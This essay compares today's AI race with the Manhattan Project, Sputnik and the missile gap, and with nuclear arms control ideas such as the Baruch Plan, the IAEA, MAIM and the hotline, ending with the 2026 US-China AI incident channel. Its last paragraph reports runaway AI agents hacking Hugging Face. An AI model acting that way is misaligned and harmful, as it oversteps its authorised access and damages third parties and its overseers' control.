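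Martin and Halina were writing in about 2019, and the science behind AI has advanced a lot since then. Nobody has a full theory of intelligence, but developers have a method that keeps working, which is to train larger models with more computing power and then train them further on difficult tasks. Money can fix a shortage of computing power, just as it could fix the shortage of uranium.

Martin and Halina could say that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's wartime spending, but private investment has since grown much larger. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. That is about 2 per cent of American GDP and five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, though some of the spending is abroad. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for computing for government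 customers, ten times what the agencies had committed to Genesis. Unlike the bomb project in 1942, which could not have succeeded without public money, AI companies would carry on without Genesis.

### No finish line, and a public product

After the test in New Mexico, everyone at Los Alamos knew that they had succeeded, but there is no comparable test for AGI. The commission's definition covers "all cognitive domains", but a model can be far better than any person at mathematics and still do an ordinary office job badly. Two officials could therefore look at the same model and disagree about whether the country had acquired AGI. Genesis's target of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade is at least as hard to measure.

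The Manhattan Project had a definite goal, so Groves could cancel any work that did not bring the bomb closer, and his scientists could expect the emergency to end. In a race to an AI capability that nobody can recognise, people have no point at which to stop or to go back to the precautions they skipped.

AI companies also sell their product, so secrecy like the Manhattan Project's would cut them off from the customers who help pay for the work. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world compares with releasing a powerful, general-purpose capability to the public. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks that the stakes may be as high as with the atomic bomb, but that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

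Competitors are also much closer in AI. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but in November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed close to the frontier at a lower price. A crash programme might still produce a lead, but it would probably last only months.

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison fails mainly because of where the money comes from. Tooze wrote in the *Financial Times* in October 2026 that AI came from the private sector, out of the same commercial logic as search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, and now they also depend on Wall Street. In an accompanying post, *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze complains that such analogies are comforting because people already know how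 the story ended. People who invoke the Manhattan Project talk more about Los Alamos than about Hiroshima.

That post repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference suggests that AI would be harder to stop. But the Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose disappeared, even though it had no shareholders.

Gibbons argues that people who use the nuclear analogy have also neglected safety, and that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project's physicists could assess one major danger by calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others understood the relevant reactions reasonably well, and they worked through the physics and concluded that it would not. AI developers can test a model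 before releasing it, but they have no comparable calculation to show that a more capable one will do what they intend.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Szilard and many of his colleagues were refugees who knew the German physicists personally and respected them. After April 1940, Germany also controlled a factory in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors.

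The Americans did not know that the German army had concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had handed the research to civilians. That June, before Groves took charge of the American project, Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer came away with the impression that a bomb was years off and approved only modest funds. By the end of the war Heisenberg's group had still not built a working reactor, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942.

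By the beginning of 1944, British intelligence had largely worked out that German nuclear work was confined to small-scale research, and had told the Americans. Groves was not convinced. Before the Normandy landings, the US Army stored radiation detectors in Britain in case the Germans spread radioactive material on the beaches.

Better evidence came that November, when the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit following the advancing armies, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, read them and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in time. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would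 use it.

### Why nearly all the scientists stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, is the one scientist known to have left Los Alamos as a matter of conscience. He had joined because he was afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had given up trying, and he left in December.

Most of Rotblat's colleagues had not seen the Alsos findings, which Groves kept to a small circle. But that can't fully explain why they stayed, because they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory then worked harder than ever. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues had given him. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and wanted to leave the argument about its use until afterwards. Others were worried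 about their careers. Rotblat may have misremembered conversations from forty years earlier, but other accounts are similar. Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's divisions, later said that leaving when Germany surrendered had not occurred to him.

The project also came to serve other purposes. In May 1943 the committee supervising it discussed a Japanese naval base as the first target. Oppenheimer told doubters that the world needed to know about the bomb before it settled the terms of peace. Some scientists objected to how the government meant to use the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, collected about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, who never saw it.

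*Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) finds that the Manhattan Project scientists' reasons for working on the bomb sound very like those of people who now build AI while saying it might destroy civilisation. In both cases, people joined because they feared that someone worse would get there first, and curiosity and colleagues then gave them other reasons to stay. The similarity matters because these motives keep a project going. AI researchers can leave more easily, since they are not in a guarded town in the middle of a war, but many would give up a great deal of money by leaving.

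### The rival Groves was not racing

The Soviet Union learned about the project partly because of its secrecy. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. The Soviets also had spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently gave them some of the same information.

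Groves had divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required. This kept the project's purpose secret from most of its workers and from the American public, but Fuchs's job required him to understand the design. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets only a year or two, because their scientists were good and their main difficulty was finding enough uranium.

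The Soviet bomb surprised the Americans. Groves had thought the Soviets might need twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The US government had also misjudged Germany's progress during the war, but in that case it had overestimated it.

### What if the Allies had known earlier?

Opponents of a new Manhattan Project often say that the first race was imaginary. Common Dreams argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project got going. This is true, but nobody in Washington knew it, so using it to criticize the 1942 decision relies on hindsight. It would be fairer to ask what better intelligence would have changed.

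Groves learned in November 1944 that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and he continued the project. Believing the British assessment at the start of that year would probably have made little difference, because the large plants were already under construction and Japan had become a target.

News that Germany was not pursuing a bomb might have mattered most in the summer of 1942. Roosevelt did not approve the full industrial programme until December, and the armed forces wanted the same engineers and materials for weapons that would certainly work. Without the German threat, he might have kept the bomb as a research project until the war was over. But the Allies would have needed a source close to Speer, and leaders willing to bet that Speer would not change his mind. They also had a reason to go ahead without a German threat, since a British scientific committee had argued in 1941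 that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

Earlier knowledge might have delayed the bomb by some years but probably would not have prevented it. A delay could still have mattered a great deal. Stalin made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, and a slower American programme would have given his spies less to steal. It is much harder to say whether a later start would have made international control easier, because that depends on the kind of long chain of events Levy warns about.

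### Claims about a rival's progress

The more useful lesson of the German case is that a rival's ability and intention need separate evidence. Szilard was right that Germany had the scientists and the uranium, but he wrongly inferred that it would make an all-out effort to build a bomb. The case does not show that rivals are usually further behind than people fear. The missile gap of the late 1950s was another overestimate, but the Soviet atomic bomb project is a counterexample. Drawing a general rule from Germany alone would repeat what politicians do with Munich.

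China's ability in AI is much easier to judge than Germany's ability to build an atomic bomb was, because anyone can download many Chinese models and test them. But a good model from a private company does not show whether the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt to reach AGI, and companies may have better models they have not released. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) ask how real the race is and argue that preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked.

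The House report also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher measures against this, so it has some reason to emphasise the problem. If the finding is right, it weakens the argument for simply going faster, because each American advance also helps China, as the Los Alamos bomb design helped the Soviets. Copying is also easier now, since a company can open an account with an American chatbot and ask it thousands of questions, whereas Fuchs had to meet a courier in Santa Fe.

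Russell Alexander asked what new fact would change the swine flu plan. The same question would have been useful to Groves, who had built a programme to beat Germany without saying what he would do if Germany was not competing. He therefore had no planned response to the news from Strasbourg. The Genesis order has the same gap. It states that America is in a race for dominance in AI but names no finding about any competitor that would lead the government to slow down or stop.

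## Sputnik moments, from 1957 to DeepSeek and Kimi

Much of the language of the AI race comes from the autumn of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A "Sputnik moment" is now any achievement by a rival that shocks a country into thinking it has fallen behind. Politicians like the analogy because the Americans responded by spending money on science and reached the Moon first. But the Americans also began a huge missile build-up, partly out of fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist.

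### The autumn of 1957

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October the same kind of rocket, the R-7, put Sputnik into orbit, where anyone with a shortwave radio could hear it. A month later the half-tonne Sputnik 2 carried a dog into orbit. On 6 December an American rocket carrying a satellite the size of a grapefruit rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras.

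On 7 November, between those last two launches, President Eisenhower received a secret report from a committee named after its first chairman, the lawyer Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower had asked in the spring for a study of fallout shelters, but the committee had widened it to cover all of American defence. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, roughly half of it for shelters, when the whole defence budget was around $40 billion a year. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the *Washington Post* published the gist of the report before Christmas.

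Eisenhower was less worried than the committee, for reasons he could not make public. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told him that the army could have launched a satellite more than a year earlier. The government had chosen to keep its scientific satellite separate from its military rockets. Quarles added that the Soviets had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally". No country had objected to Sputnik passing overhead, which would make it harder for Moscow to object to the spy satellites the Americans were developing. Secret U-2 flights had also been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no deployed missiles. On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

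Polls suggest that the public reaction to Sputnik was milder than the national panic people now remember. Gallup questioned people in Washington and Chicago within days of the launch. Half thought it was a serious blow to American prestige, but 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. The pollster Samuel Lubell found on his travels around the country that most people repeated what Eisenhower had told them. Gallup polled only two cities, and worry probably grew after the December explosion. Even so, the loudest alarm came from politicians, journalists and scientists. The physicist Edward Teller said the country had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor. George Reedy, an aide to the Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson, advised him that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water".

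### What the alarm paid for

In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which later paid for much of the early research on artificial intelligence. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years, including $295 million for student loans and $280 million for equipment to teach science, mathematics and languages. The act also created 5,500 graduate fellowships. NASA opened in October.

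Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted such a law for years, but their bills had failed in disputes over segregation and Catholic schools. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled the bill, later said that he had seen Sputnik as an opening and had suggested putting "defense" in the title. Supporters were using the shock to justify the law, which was probably a good one anyway, because its value depended on whether the country had enough scientists and linguists, regardless of who had the better rocket.

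The missile programme depended much more on what the Soviets were doing. Sputnik proved that they could build a powerful long-range rocket, but it did not show how many they were making. American analysts estimated the number from what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made a great effort, and Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that he was turning out missiles like sausages.

| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
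|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1960 at the latest, 500 by mid-1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The United States had about forty ICBMs by then, as well as missile submarines and more than a thousand bombers. The R-7 was a superb launcher for satellites but a poor weapon. It took hours to prepare and needed an enormous, exposed launch pad, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design.

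John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In February 1961 his own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there wasn't one, but the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The scare had also led the United States to offer shorter-range missiles to its NATO allies in December 1957. Some of them ended up in Turkey, and these were the missiles that McGeorge Bundy had to remind Kennedy about during the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because his bluff had been exposed and they were a cheap way to make up for having so few that could reach America from Soviet territory. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The American build-up, a response to a gap that didn't exist, was one cause of this arms race.

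Some of the military responses to Sputnik were reasonable, since nobody in 1957 could rule out a Soviet crash programme. Keeping some bombers on alert was a sensible precaution that a president could reverse. The best investment was probably Corona, the spy satellite programme Eisenhower approved in February 1958. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and its pictures did much to end fears of a missile gap.

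### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

American leaders have used the phrase for all sorts of things since. President Obama applied it in 2011 to the need for research and clean energy, and General Mark Milley said in 2021 that a Chinese hypersonic weapon test was very close to a Sputnik moment. (Others have used it for the effect in China of AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go.)

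DeepSeek, an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the Washington think tank FDD published *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) under a headline saying that R1 reportedly surpassed leading American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) describes R1 as broadly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. R1's main novelty was its price of $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

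DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, of about $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason. Outside estimates for comparable American models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. But DeepSeek's larger figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on the company's claims.

Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of them, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, so investors were reacting to the sudden attention as much as to new information. But Nvidia's sales kept growing, as Taboga points out, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. Cheaper AI may have increased demand for chips by leading people to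 use more of it, although revenue might have grown as fast without R1.

The political reading, that China was catching up, has held up better. Taboga used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, closed models from four leading American companies fell from 64 to 23 per cent of use on OpenRouter. Their use still grew nearly fortyfold, because total use grew more than a hundredfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the change was probably smaller among businesses that have built their systems around one supplier.

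On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the announcement of R1 was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a longer speech the next day, published by Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he called it "all but official" that China was catching up and asked for legislation and investment so that the United States could win. He had wanted both before anyone in the Senate was talking about DeepSeek. Like the education act's sponsors, he used a shock to promote an existing plan, which doesn't make the plan a bad one.

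Others used R1 to support different plans. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, as Steidler reports in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. Some observers thought it showed that American export controls on chips were at best futile, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, while a House committee asked whether chips were getting past the controls. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that the real lesson was that "we are at war with China" (quoted in Povolny (2025), *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). The Sputnik comparison does little to help anyone choose between these policies, because it can support so many of them.

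### Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, people were using the phrase "Sputnik moment" without a particular event to prompt it. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) used it on 2 July, and on 13 July *Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, 2026) objected that it carried a Cold War idea of zero-sum rivalry. Both appeared before Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July.

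K3 was close to the best American models. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was not another R1, because running the whole index on K3 cost only 29 per cent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, by Taboga's calculation, and K3 was about half as fast.

American share indices fell almost exactly as much as they had over R1, with the S&P 500 down 1.5 per cent each time. Nvidia lost 4.6 per cent instead of 17, and the heaviest losses fell on Moonshot's Chinese competitors, with Zhipu down 35 per cent and MiniMax 17. A wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran affected the same days, so these figures can't isolate the effect of K3. They are consistent with investors seeing K3 as a new competitor rather than a reason to expect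 less demand for chips. Analysts could now use R1 as a source case, and Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that they expected demand for computing to keep rising.

Washington argued about how Moonshot had built K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) gives the details, and Stan (2026), in *White House*, adds that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weaker evidence of China's independent ability than Sputnik was of the Soviet Union's, and it strengthens the case for enforcing the controls. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) took the opposite view on policy, arguing that banning Chinese models in the United States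 would handicap American researchers while everyone else went on using them.

Better evidence came within days. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts had thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". On 23 July the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The result applied only to one model in one month, since the next release could close the gap. Still, the assessment took a week to produce, whereas Americans waited almost four years after Sputnik for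 a reliable count of Soviet missiles.

Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more. This is a closer parallel with 1957 than the one most commentators drew. In both cases a rival had shown that it could build one excellent system, and observers assumed it could also deploy that system on a large scale. The parallel is imperfect because K3, unlike the R-7, is a file that other companies can download and run on their own chips.

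### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder studied how people described DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared American government documents, articles on Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and posts on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at how the writers in each group linked physical things, such as chips, data centres and model weights, to political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness.

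DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell it in China. American officials saw the chip as a leak in their export controls. Articles on Xinhuanet treated it as proof that the American blockade had failed, and one said that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users mostly connected it with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software. These are the dominant readings in each set of texts, not measures of how many people held them, and Reddit and Zhihu users are keener on technology than most Americans or Chinese. But the Zhihu engineers' remark is a useful corrective to both governments, because China had made a very good model while still relying on an American supplier.

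Liu and Widder argue from this that describing a race helps create one. Officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, these change what companies do, and officials then cite the changes as proof of the race. Their clearest example is chip controls, which led Nvidia to make the H800. A Chinese company did well with that chip, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls.

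The argument is persuasive about controls, partly because officials can read almost any result as support for them. If a weak Chinese model shows that the controls work and a strong one shows that they are being evaded, no Chinese model can count against them. The missile gap also shows that a mistaken belief in a race can help to create one. Even people who dislike the race may feel they have to join it. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

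Liu and Widder's argument is less persuasive about money. They say that belief in scale pays for data centres, which then seem to confirm the belief. But American companies would probably have built most of them without any talk of China, because they are competing with each other for customers. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the same point to argue that the US–China race began as a fiction. Talk didn't produce R1's test scores either, and anyone could check those by downloading the model.

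Some of the talk of an AI race certainly preceded the shock over DeepSeek. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release and six days before Nvidia's fall, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as a repeat of arguments that Wang and other technology executives had made for years. DeepSeek gave them a better example to support a conclusion they had already reached.

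### Can an exaggerated alarm do good?

The usual defence of Sputnik comparisons is that a country that thinks it is ahead needs a fright. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, wrote that Americans' confidence in their lead in money and chips now "looks like hubris". The defence has some merit. Congress passed a large education bill within a year of Sputnik, after refusing to do so for years. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released open-weight models of its own, which Taboga sees partly as a response to competition from open models.

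Alarm about a rival's progress doesn't determine which policies should follow. The alarm over Sputnik in 1957 helped produce student loans, the Corona spy satellites and a thousand Minuteman missiles, and supporters of each said at the time that the country was in danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the fear of losing to China has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. A Lawfare article objects that the race metaphor makes the modest benefits of being ahead seem like absolute requirements, so officials stop weighing the drawbacks as they would for any other technology.

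Policymakers can sort the proposals by asking which would still be worthwhile if the rival turned out to be further behind than it looked. Training engineers would be, and so would testing Chinese models as soon as they come out. Dropping a safety rule to save three months makes sense only if those months would make a decisive difference, and whoever proposes it should have to show that with evidence about China rather than an analogy to Sputnik.

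## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI agreements

People who want limits on AI look to the decades after Hiroshima, while those who invoke the Manhattan Project or Sputnik usually want faster AI development. Over those decades, governments tried to put atomic energy under common ownership, then to inspect it, and finally to manage a rivalry in which each side could destroy the other. Scholars and company executives have proposed AI versions of these arrangements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a small one, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

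### The Baruch Plan and common ownership

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the Americans to destroy them first. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

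*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that scholars who apply the episode to AI tend to treat it as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that a rival won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The conditions of 1946 only partly hold for AI. The United States then had a monopoly, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop before learning to build a bomb, while the Americans kept what they knew. America's lead over China in AI is probably months, so the two countries would make more equal sacrifices. But the leader also has to be willing to give up its lead. Truman at least made an offer, whereas *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant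 to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Transferring ownership would also be harder, because private companies own most of the data centres and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Unfairness may not have been why the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin's own bomb programme had been urgent for ten months when Baruch presented the plan, and Stalin would probably have rejected any scheme that sent foreign inspectors around the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz covers, also blame American secrecy and domestic politics. If Stalin was always going to refuse, a fairer plan would have failed too, and we can learn little from the case about locking in a lead.

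### The inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, is a more popular model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited it as a guide for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a body on its scale. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

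This works partly because bomb material is scarce and making it looks different from running a power station. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out, a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from used fuel. (The line is a little less sharp than that, since France and Japan have separated plutonium to make reactor fuel.)

It also works because the main suppliers wanted it to. In the 1960s Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership, which produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Of McNamara's eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. But the agency has also failed badly. It missed a large secret programme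 in Iraq in the 1980s, and it could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company makes most of these chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling and expect China to catch up eventually. Trained models are even easier to pass on, and Chinese companies already give many of theirs away, so the cartel lacks China, one of the two main suppliers.

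People who propose an "IAEA for AI" also tend to overlook that the agency does not police the weapons of the United States or China, which are both recognised nuclear powers under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency is a model for keeping a technology from other countries, so it offers little guidance on how Washington and Beijing might restrain each other. The treaties in which the Americans and Soviets limited their own missiles are better analogies for that.

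### Mutual assured destruction and sabotage

Those treaties grew out of a stalemate. By the 1960s each superpower had, or soon would have, enough weapons in submarines and hardened silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This situation, known as mutual assured destruction, gave both leaders a strong reason not to strike first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces how both sides kept looking for an advantage anyway, by putting more warheads on each missile and building better defences. The treaties that followed limited the weapons that made the stalemate unstable. New START, the last of these treaties between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026.

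In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. Each country knows this and so doesn't try. They think this standoff already exists, because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage.

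Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a government acts only in retaliation for an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its judgement of how far a rival has got. American officials badly misjudged both the German bomb programme and the missile gap, and AI would have no equivalent of a test explosion to settle the question.

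A better analogy for MAIM is the preventive attack on a nuclear programme. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq responded with the larger, secret programme that IAEA inspectors missed. A country that lost a data centre to an attack might likewise build the next one underground or spread the work over many sites.

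Supporters of MAIM can reply that it doesn't need to be reliable to be useful, since even a moderate chance of sabotage might make a government more cautious. Hackers can also ruin a training run without killing anyone. But secret sabotage deters poorly if the victim blames its own engineers. Fujimoto and Benz quote a standard history of nuclear strategy, according to which deterrence depends on "how threats are communicated and understood".

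MAIM puts data centres at risk, but nuclear strategy can also support using deterrence to protect them. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure.

### The hotline and the September 2026 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took around twelve hours to arrive in full. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he had the news read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. They first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

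The message was useful because Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, Soviet forces might have misread their movements, and someone in Moscow was there to receive it. The last condition is not always met. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister.

The AI channel came out of trade talks. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include an emergency line. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), Bessent wanted the two sides to work out protocols for runaway AI agents and for groups outside any government's control. Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan in Washington later that week.

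In a very short commitment, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' texts and compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it AI and has "in November". These passages contain no limits on AI, no inspections and no definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

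It is not clear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Neither a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), nor Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel.

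Both accounts describe a principle. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "major" could exempt many operations, and neither account includes any way to check compliance.

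Like the hotline, the new channel does not require the two sides to trust each other or stop competing. Washington tightened its controls on AI chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The comparison is weaker when it comes to what each government knows. Johnson could find out where his aircraft were, but an AI company may learn of an accident long before its government does. After the September talks, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for a case in which runaway agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would have to tell Washington about such an incident before Washington could warn Beijing.

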